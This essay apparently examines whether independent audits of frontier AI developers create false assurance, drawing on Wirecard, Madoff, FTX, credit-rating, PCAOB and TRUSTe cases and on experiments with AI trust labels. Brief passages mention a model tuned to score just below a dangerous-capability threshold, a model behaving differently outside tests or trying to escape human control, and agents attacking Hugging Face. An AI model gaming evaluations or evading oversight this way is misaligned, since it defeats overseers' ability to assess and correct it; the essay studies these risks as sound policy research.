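Wirecard reported large profits from card payments that partner companies, mostly in Asia, supposedly processed on its behalf. It told its auditor, EY, that a trustee held the money in trust accounts. EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros supposedly in the trust accounts probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency. German lawmakers later blamed both EY and the country's finance minister, according to the Associated Press' *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021).

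Martin Wambach, an investigator for the German parliament, went through EY's working papers and 40,000 emails. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, he found that EY had relied on verbal assurances from executives on key questions in its Wirecard audits for 2014 to 2016. For 2018, EY seemed to have checked the revenue from the partner business only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator* reports that EY approved the 2016 accounts after raising about 20 issues, several of them substantial.

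Confirmations from the trustee and the partners looked like outside evidence but were not much better than Wirecard's own word, because Wirecard had chosen the trustee and did business with the partners. EY needed to hear from the banks, through contacts it had found itself. Alexander Geschonneck of the rival firm KPMG led a special audit of Wirecard. He told MPs that his team's work "was not rocket science" and that for 2016 to 2018 there were no bank documents at all for the accounts, the NZ Herald reported.

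In 2020 EY tried a much better test by asking Wirecard to move 440 million euros out of the accounts in four instalments. A company with the money could have done this in days. Wirecard kept postponing, and managers at the banks then admitted that the confirmations EY had received were "spurious", according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor*. EY could easily have asked for such a transfer years earlier.

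EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and people at Wirecard did go to great lengths to deceive it. A Munich court later declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated Wirecard's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forgeries. The parliamentary inquiry found that EY could and should have checked that the partner business worked as described, since EY had itself written a paper on how Wirecard should account for that business, according to translated passages published by European Investors.

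A lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office leaked internal documents to the Financial Times, which published its suspicions in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by investigating the newspaper. Wirecard commissioned a special audit from KPMG to clear its name, but KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits. Wirecard's years of clean audit reports had probably helped it by giving the regulator a reason to believe the company over the journalists.

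### Madoff and FTX

Bernard Madoff's investment firm claimed to hold tens of billions of dollars in securities for its clients. Its auditor was David Friehling, the only active accountant in a small practice outside New York City. In March 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Friehling with fraud. It alleged that from 1991 to 2008 he had certified Madoff's accounts and controls without a meaningful audit, and had never checked that the securities existed (SEC, 2009). For years he told the accountants' professional body that he did no audits, so that other accountants would not review his work. He pleaded guilty in November 2009.

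Friehling's reports used the standard wording, so they looked just like reports from real audits. A careful investor could still have noticed that Madoff's huge firm had a tiny auditor. Several private firms examined Madoff before investing, saw warning signs and stayed away, according to Cooley's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled*. Other investors were reassured because the SEC had examined him.

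The SEC investigated Madoff repeatedly after receiving detailed complaints, including several from an analyst named Harry Markopolos. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC staff his account number at the clearing house where his trades should have appeared. He expected it to be "game over" by Monday, the ABA Journal reports, but nobody checked. The *SEC Office of Inspector General's Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that financial or other inappropriate ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work. So the SEC had the independence that Andersen lacked and legal powers that no AI evaluator has, yet it missed a fraud that one enquiry would have exposed. Many of the examiners were inexperienced and were looking for a different offence. The scheme ended in December 2008, when frightened clients asked for more money than Madoff had.

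John Ray, who took over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX when it went bankrupt, divided its businesses into four groups. According to his court filing (Ray, 2022), FTX's two auditors had given opinions on two of these groups for 2021. One of the other two groups contained Alameda Research, the founder's hedge fund, which had secretly taken billions of dollars of the exchange's customer deposits.

Prager Metis, the auditor of FTX's main international exchange, issued two audit reports between February 2021 and April 2022, according to the SEC (2024). The regulator alleged that the firm had misrepresented its compliance with auditing standards and, above all, had failed to understand how much risk came from the exchange's relationship with Alameda. An AI auditor would make a similar error by examining a developer's public product without asking what the internal models can reach. But FTX's auditors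 could have asked why the exchange was so entangled with Alameda even without permission to audit Alameda itself. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) describes audit papers that apparently nobody had reviewed. Prager Metis paid $745,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

The news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Ray, who had earlier managed what remained of Enron, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" (Axios, *Bankrupt FTX's new chief describes "unprecedented" failure of corporate controls*, 2022).

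### Who pays for a credit rating?

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA (extremely safe) down to D (in default). John Moody published the first ratings of securities in 1909 and sold them to investors as a book. No law required anyone to use them, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that they changed bond yields and reduced differences in what investors knew. Outside opinions can therefore be useful when the reader pays for them.

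Since the 1970s the largest rating agencies have charged mainly the *issuer*, the company or bank that sells the bond. Moody's switched to this issuer-pays model in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. Between those dates, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, often for rating the same bond. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to isolate the effect of who pays. In a sample of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's until S&P switched, after which S&P's rose to match them. A stronger economy could not explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

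S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This makes the conflict of interest a better explanation than a general change in S&P's methods. In their summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. The rise was also far too small to explain what happened to mortgage bonds thirty years later.

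Those bonds were much harder to rate. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. Losses hit the junior bonds first, so the senior ones could be safe even if many borrowers defaulted. Banks then pooled junior bonds from many such deals and split the pool into senior and junior bonds again, to make a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO). Most of a CDO could get an AAA rating even though none of the bonds in it had one.

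Whether it deserved that rating depended heavily on how likely the bonds were to default together. Suppose, for illustration, that a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior investors lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each bond has a 41% chance of default if they fall and a 1% chance if they don't. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the senior investors now lose money about 10% of the time. The agencies' models allowed for some connection between defaults, but much too little.

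The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006. But a downgraded bond doesn't necessarily lose money. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, calculated that mortgage bonds originally rated AAA, excluding CDOs and government-backed bonds, had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That loss is much smaller than the downgrades suggest, but it is still bad for bonds that investors thought almost riskless, and the CDOs did far worse.

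Issuers could also shop for ratings. Agencies often gave a preliminary opinion before they were hired, so an issuer could hire the most generous one. Shopping raises the published rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one step on the scale. The highest of their three ratings will be about 0.85 steps too high on average, and this bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping when a product is so complicated that honest experts disagree, which was true of CDOs and is true of AI safety.

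Ratings shopping also makes leniency profitable. *Do rating agencies benefit* reports that Moody's and Fitch gained larger fees and market share when they recalibrated their ratings of American municipal bonds and many went up. The policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects the same of competing AI auditors. He points out that a rating agency that refused to be lenient would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. S&P, for example, paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle suits over its pre-crisis ratings.

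From July 2007 banks issued almost no new subprime mortgage bonds, so S&P had nothing to gain in that market from flattering the issuers who paid for its ratings. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) shows that S&P still kept many ratings far too high, which is the best evidence against blaming the payment model. In July 2008 UBS analysts predicted that 257 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose all their principal, but S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade, meaning fairly safe. All 257 eventually defaulted with a total loss. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to rate the bonds accurately.

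Lucas's test is imperfect because he worked on the UBS predictions and is comparing S&P with some of his own team's best calls. S&P also had reasons besides new fees to move slowly, since investors could quote every downgrade in court as an admission of error. But it is hard to believe that a highly competent agency would have left so many doomed bonds with good ratings for so long. Lucas does put part of the blame on issuer-pays, because an agency that could make money without being good at analysis had let its skills decay. Regulators contributed by tying banks' capital requirements to ratings, which gave many investors their own reason to like inflated ratings.

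Having investors pay doesn't remove the conflict either. In an experiment summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. For AI audits, this evidence suggests that paying evaluators from a common fund would remove a real bias. It would not help an evaluator that doesn't know how to find the problem, and AI evaluation is a much newer skill than credit analysis was in 2007.

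### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit inspectors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The law bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and makes the lead partners rotate every five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, must hire the auditor, and chief executives must personally certify the accounts. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the limits on consulting seemed to be working, but rating agencies had no equivalent. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services.

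The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision, to inspect auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, plus a few at random, then read the auditor's files. The most serious ordinary finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. These inspections are similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the inspectors check the auditor's evidence and don't repeat the measurements.

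Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

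More than twenty years after Enron, inspectors found that one in four of the audits they examined at the largest firms in 2023 lacked enough evidence. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than this figure suggests.

It is unclear whether the fall to 8% reflects better audits. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical of the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that chance alone would produce the fall from 2024 about once in 14,000 times, so something must have changed. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of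 the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shed staff. Auditors may privately challenge findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board removed some of them. One reason for his suspicion is that the board dated the four largest firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating them all on the same day the year before. He concedes that he is speculating about a process that the law keeps secret.

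The older figures give his argument mixed support. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives a combined deficiency rate for the four firms of 12% in 2020, rising to 26% by 2022. The 8% rate in 2024 is therefore less unusual than the past three years make it look. But either audits became about twice as likely to be deficient in two years and then improved threefold in the next two, or the rate depends a good deal on how strict the inspectors are. The pandemic may explain some of the rise, but it doesn't explain much of the fall.

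Auditors can also cheat on an inspection. In 2013 PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG then hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential files with him. In March 2016 another official gave a former colleague at KPMG the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG had already signed those audits, but its teams had 45 days to complete their files. Senior staff used the time to review and revise the files on seven banks.

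PCAOB inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' allowances for bad loans. That year they made no criticism of the general allowances, and they held up two of the bank audits as models. After KPMG discovered and reported the scheme, the PCAOB inspected its audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in this area in six. The sample was small, and the replacement banks may have been riskier. Still, the comparison suggests that advance notice made a large difference, even though the audits were already over and KPMG could change only the record of them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and now locks its files within two business days.

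Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those with clients listed in America. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls. The countries that refused differ from the rest in other ways, so inspection may not account for the whole difference. Even with inspection, faults remain common in audits of brokerage firms, the kind of business Madoff ran. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of those inspected in 2025 had faults.

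The PCAOB is changing what it inspects. In September the PCAOB (2026) loosened its rules on audit firms' quality control and dropped a requirement for an outside check on it. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved the changes on 2 November. The board's chair wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on each firm's system of controls. A good system should improve thousands of audits that no inspector will read. But PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls while missing the leak to Cambridge Analytica, and inspectors need to read individual files to see whether an auditor got the bank to confirm that the money was there.

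An overseer can therefore give false assurance too. If the PCAOB has become more lenient, investors will see lower deficiency rates and trust auditors more, and they won't be able to find out why the rates fell because the process is secret. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. It would face the same risk and have fewer firms to compare.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

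Accountants have agreed rules on what counts as cash, debt and profit, but auditors of AI developers have no comparable definition of a safe model. This makes it harder to prove that a developer's statement is false, because the developer can nearly always defend a vague claim. But detailed rules can be gamed. Enron built partnerships around the 3% test, and a developer could similarly tune a model to score just below a numerical threshold for dangerous capability.

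A financial auditor can also get records from people the client doesn't control. A bank knows whether it holds 1.9 billion euros, and a clearing house knows whether Madoff traded. No outsider keeps an equivalent record of what a developer's internal agents did or why managers released a model. The closest equivalent may be records of computing use, which a cloud company could give the auditor if the developer rents its computers. But several of the largest developers own their data centres, and even complete records of computing use wouldn't show what the model learned.

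An AI auditor has one advantage over Wirecard's auditor, who could not see the money and had to ask others about it. With enough access, an AI auditor can run the model directly, repeat a suspicious test a thousand times, and give a copy of the model to a second team. The model might still behave differently outside the test.

The biggest difference between financial and AI audits is how failures come to light. Enron, Wirecard, Madoff and FTX all ran out of cash, which no audit report could hide. A developer with a dangerous model, however, may make more money every year. If nobody misuses the model or catches it misbehaving, a worthless audit will look as good as an excellent one. If the model does cause serious harm, the victims may never have read the report or dealt with the developer, whereas most of Enron's investors had at least chosen to invest.

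Even if every problem eventually came to light, there are too few frontier developers to show which auditors are good. Moody's rated tens of thousands of mortgage securities, so the scale of its error was clear. Suppose that all six companies that signed the White House accord get clean reports, and that their chances of having a serious problem are independent. The chance that all six are sound is 31% with the weak auditor in the earlier example and 67% with the thorough one. Even learning for certain that all six had been sound would therefore favour the thorough auditor over the weak one by only about two to one.

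## Do audits raise confidence even when they reveal little?

Readers can't learn from experience which auditors to believe, because there are so few developers and their failures may never come to light. An audit that checks little does harm if people trust a developer more because of it, don't notice how little the auditor did, and act on that trust. There is decent evidence that certificates can raise trust in AI products. There is much less evidence on whether people give less weight to a poor certificate, and very little on how certificates change what people do.

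Most of the experiments use certification labels on hypothetical AI products, not audit reports on developers. They are still a reasonable place to start looking for false assurance, because a label is much like a clean audit report reduced to its conclusion.

### Labels on AI products

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Participants imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to screen applicants. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation, and others saw none. Both groups then rated MyJob's competence, its good intentions and their willingness to use it on scales from 1 to 7. A second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. A third experiment used a sample representative of the UK population and also tested the detailed label on low-stakes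 systems, such as a music recommender.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in competence rating | Gain in good intentions rating | Gain in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (same) | Detailed | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A gain of two points on a seven-point scale is very large and probably exaggerated. De Almeida and colleagues recruited participants for the first two experiments through social media and direct messages, and the effects shrank when they used a better sample. Even the third experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which sounds a little like it failed a test. Participants also had almost no other information about MyJob to weigh against the label.

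In the second experiment, the detailed label still scored about half a point higher than the simple one on both kinds of trust. It described what the certifier had looked for, but not how thoroughly the certifier had checked or what it had found.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Without a label, participants' trust averaged 49 out of 100 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and 67 for low-stakes ones such as route planning. Trust rose when they rated the same systems again with a certification label. However, participants gave both ratings in one 15-minute survey, so many could probably guess what the researchers expected.

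Other researchers found no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and letting an online bank's adviser invest some of it. One group was told that the adviser was an AI certified by TÜV, an organisation Germans know for inspecting cars. They trusted the AI no more than people who were told nothing about its quality (3.06 against 3.16 on a five-point scale). The groups were large enough to rule out a gain of much more than a tenth of a point.

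One possible reason is that the description of the certificate added a warning that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". If one sentence can cancel the effect of a label, honest wording would be a cheap remedy for false assurance. But Tausch and colleagues didn't test the certificate without the warning, and their product and certifier also differed from those in the MyJob experiments. (Nationality is a less likely explanation, since most participants in the first two MyJob experiments lived in Germany too.)

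Another possibility is that labels help only products that people would otherwise distrust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI, and Tausch and colleagues report that Wischnewski's team explained the result this way. If that explanation is right, an audit would reassure people most about the developers they trust least.

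The FinBot experiment did raise one kind of confidence. Participants who read that FinBot had a mathematical proof of correctness felt they understood it better than participants who read nothing about its quality, even though the description contained hardly any information about how FinBot chose investments.

### Which differences do readers notice?

People seem to care who issued a certificate. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany, varying several features of a product at once to see which ones mattered. The choice of certifying organisation affected trust most. How often the certifier checked, and against what criteria, mattered moderately, and self-certification had a negligible effect. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust among people who trusted its issuer. In *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of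 AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, the effect of a label on AI hiring depended heavily on whether applicants trusted the label itself.

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). The interviewees most often chose an unbiased third party to issue the labels. They also wanted auditors without financial ties to the companies, and some worried that a label could lead to "blind trust".

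So people would probably give less credit to a developer that certified itself, or to an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest. But a trusted name is a poor guide to how thorough an audit was. Andersen, EY and PwC were famous when they approved the accounts or controls of Enron, Wirecard and Facebook. Participants in Kahdan and colleagues' study could also see the features of each certificate, whereas a developer's press release may include only the auditor's name and the favorable findings.

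For high-risk uses, the same participants trusted certification of the AI application more than certification of how the company developed it or managed its AI. A quick test of a model might therefore reassure the public more than a much harder audit of its developer.

Readers can also follow a graded scale. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants labelled as having low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level. This gives some support to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that every audit report should state its level of assurance. But Pfeuffer's participants saw all the levels and knew which was best. Someone who reads only that a developer achieved "AAL-1" could easily mistake level one for the top grade.

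Before they learned about the labels, Pfeuffer's participants trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with an intermediate label. They were far more trusting than Milgrom's buyer, who assumes that a seller who discloses nothing is hiding the worst. The third MyJob experiment suggests that this trust depends on not knowing about labels, because people who had seen a label on one AI system trusted a second, unlabelled system less. If audits become common, unaudited developers may lose some trust, which would give them a reason to get an audit, perhaps the cheapest they can find.

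Even people who read a label may misunderstand what it covers. Only 2 of Scharowski and colleagues' 12 interviewees thought the definition of one criterion, "fair user interaction", matched what they had expected. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor (1999), who found that WebTrust, a seal that vouched for an online shop's business and security practices, raised buyers' expectations of the quality of the shop's goods.

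None of these experiments made the audit worse while keeping the auditor and the wording the same. Doing so would reveal little, since participants couldn't see the difference. A more useful experiment would give people complete audit reports, some stating the audit's narrow scope on page one and others stating the same limits in an appendix, and ask how likely they thought a serious problem was. No published study appears to have done this for a frontier AI developer, or to have measured false assurance from such an audit in any other way. The label experiments can't measure false assurance, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 is not a probability, and nobody can say how high the score should have been for an imaginary product.

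### What people do with the extra trust

Tausch and colleagues also asked participants how much of the imaginary €100,000 they would hand over. The average was €54,454 with the TÜV certificate and €51,673 without any information, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answers varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a real increase of up to about €10,000.

In another experiment, reported in *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, people who thought the system was certified trusted it more at first (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how well it worked. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust. But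 certification also led users of the unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often.

These users could correct their first impression because they saw the system make mistakes. A bank that uses a frontier model to summarise contracts will also learn how often the summaries are wrong, but it won't learn in the same way whether the developer guards its model weights well or whether the model would try to escape human control. A mistaken first impression could therefore last much longer for the risks that most need an audit than it did in the experiment.

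A change in what people think of an AI system may not change what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, some participants saw a warning that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users. The warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A warning about a chatbot differs from a limitation stated in an audit report, but it would be unwise to assume that readers who say they have noted an audit's limits will act differently as a result.

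Online purchases provide some evidence. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, cites research on price comparison sites, where merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers. He also points out that a website can show a seal to randomly chosen visitors and count the extra sales. Hundreds of sites paid to renew their certificates every year, which suggests that many believed the seals worked.

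### Why a lax certificate attracts bad applicants

Edelman tested whether the sites with seals deserved the extra business. He compared the members of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, with about half a million other popular sites. He judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed programs the sites offered and scanned for spyware.

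Edelman found that 50 of 924 sites with a TRUSTe certificate (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained after controlling for site popularity, and when comparing only complex sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

A dubious site may gain more from a seal than a respectable site whose visitors already trust it, and can get one just as easily if the certifier checks very little. Economists call the result *adverse selection*, meaning that the offer attracts worse-than-average applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments, and two of its requirements duplicated what federal law or the credit card networks already demanded. It handled 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not conclude that any of them required a member to change anything. As Edelman (2006) noted, a certifier paid for each certificate earns nothing by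 turning an applicant away.

None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites in January 2006 were. Edelman attributes this to users being slow to revise their opinion of the seal, which let later applicants benefit from the reputation of earlier ones. The same could happen to an AI auditor, because a careless developer will have more reason to hire an auditor whose early clients were careful.

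TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site had to change something before it was certified. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject the worst eighth of a bad group and the rest can still be bad. The fact that TRUSTe had never promised to check for spyware or junk mail would be a better defence, but visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour, which is another example of the expectation gap.

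A rival, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more carefully. Only 3 of its 287 members in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, but that is so few that the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications, attracted far fewer members than the laxer certifier, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

Adverse selection can turn a clean report into bad news. The earlier calculation of how much a clean report should reassure a reader assumed that developers with and without a problem were equally likely to hire the auditor. Suppose instead that a developer with a problem is $k$ times as likely to do so. With $cdr$ again the chance that the audit exposes the problem, a clean report should make a reader more worried than before if

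$$k(1 - cdr) > 1$$

The weak auditor misses 86.5% of problems, so a clean report from it should raise the reader's estimate of the risk if $k$ is above about 1.16. For the thorough auditor, $k$ would have to be above 3.5. If $k$ is 1.5 and the reader initially puts the risk at 20%, a clean report should raise that estimate to 24.5% if it comes from the weak auditor and lower it to 9.5% if it comes from the thorough one.

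All six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire an outside assessor, so hiring one will reveal little about any of them. Their choice of assessor may reveal more, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to choose a lenient one, just as a dubious website had more reason to choose TRUSTe than BBBOnLine.

### What lenders learn from an audit

Lenders see far more audits than the public does and lose money if they misread them. In the United States, private companies can generally choose whether to have their accounts audited. Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, found that those with audited accounts paid significantly less to borrow. *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* puts the difference at 0.69 percentage points, or $6,900 a year on a loan of $1 million.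 Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when they set the interest rate, which suggests they used what was in the accounts and didn't just check that an auditor had signed them.

Part of an audit's value can come from the decision to have one. Britain required audits of many small private companies until 2004, when it made them optional. Lennox and Pittman (2011) studied 5,139 of these companies in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*. According to Lennox's summary in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, 3,440 kept the audit in the first year and their credit ratings improved. They had also been audited the year before, so extra checking can't explain the rise. Lennox and Pittman concluded that volunteering for an audit was itself a good sign. Ratings fell for the 1,699 companies that dropped their audits. When audits were compulsory, these companies had paid their auditors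 £4,270 on average, compared with £5,680 for those that later kept the audit, which suggests that they had never wanted much of an audit.

In this case confidence rose even though the audits revealed no more than before. The added confidence was not necessarily false assurance, because a company that pays for scrutiny it could avoid may well be a safer borrower. However, the ratings reflect only the rating agency's judgment, not whether companies repaid their debts. A developer that submitted to a demanding audit before anyone required it would deserve some credit for the same reason. It would deserve much less if the audit was cheap and unlikely to find anything, since a developer with problems could volunteer for that audit as safely as one without.

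The decision to have an audit can also be a bad sign. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,420 small private firms that were not required to have an audit between 2006 and 2022. Those that chose to have one paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that didn't. Ichev and colleagues' explanation is that many risky firms bought an audit because they could not borrow easily without one, and lenders still charged them for the risk. Using one of the four largest audit firms made no difference.

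These studies suggest that lenders behave much like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. They seem to consider why a firm had an audit, and they don't treat every audit as good news. This is the best evidence against the idea that audits automatically reassure people. But unlike investors in AI developers, lenders make thousands of loans, soon find out who fails to repay, and work with accounts that follow common rules.

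So far there are more predictions than measurements of how investors respond to AI audits. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) states that a successful audit raises investors' confidence, but that statement is part of an argument for audits, not a test of their effect. Miles Brundage told Fortune that large customers and insurers might refuse to deal with developers that had no audit, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If that happens, insurance premiums will be useful evidence. An insurer that charged the same after a superficial audit as after a thorough one would either be wrongly reassured by the superficial one or not care about the risk.

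Anthropic's stock-market filings included statements about its research threshold that gave investors some real information about risk. It is not known whether the statements changed what investors would pay for the shares.

### Does an audit replace other scrutiny?

A weak audit can leave people worse off than no audit if they stop checking for themselves. Suppose that a bank's own tests of a model have a 20% chance (an illustrative figure) of exposing a serious problem, and that the weak auditor independently has its 13.5% chance. Together they have a 31% chance. If the bank cancels its tests because an auditor has already looked, the chance falls to 13.5%, below the 20% it would have been without the audit. Some of Madoff's investors made this mistake when they relied on the SEC.

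Governments can make the same substitution. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals, naming TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman writes that the companies behind TRUSTe had wanted certification in order to avoid the rules that the commission was threatening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped to found TRUSTe, told the commission that year that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. A decade later Edelman suggested that the commission might reconsider. The seals gave the commission a respectable reason not to write strict rules, though nobody can say whether it would have written them otherwise.

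The White House accord included a pledge of outside assessment and, NPR reported, a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. The administration had shown little interest in a law beforehand, so this doesn't prove that the pledge displaced one. But opponents of a law can cite the pledge even before any auditor has reported. The public dispute over Apollo's access to OpenAI may have made that harder, because it showed that an agreement to admit assessors can leave much unsettled.

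Voluntary reviews can also strengthen the case for regulation. Without METR's work, legislators would have had to rely on the companies for much of what they know about the 44 incidents at four developers and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR acknowledged that its review of the four developers was not designed to hold them robustly accountable, which is a fairly good argument for compulsory audits. Illinois passed its audit law about two months after that review appeared, though there is no evidence that the review led to the law.

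## Do laws and standards prevent empty audits?

A law that requires audits stops developers from avoiding scrutiny by never hiring an auditor, but it doesn't guarantee a useful report. New York City and the European Union required companies to commission audits of their software and services before any American state required them for frontier AI, and both cases show which details of such a law matter.

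### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers to hire an independent auditor every year if they use software to score or screen job applicants. The auditor tests the software for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish the report and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

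The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that largely replaces or steers human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it, which is the situation *Null Compliance* is named after. In nearly all the published audits, the software selected every group at more than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and left their audits unpublished.

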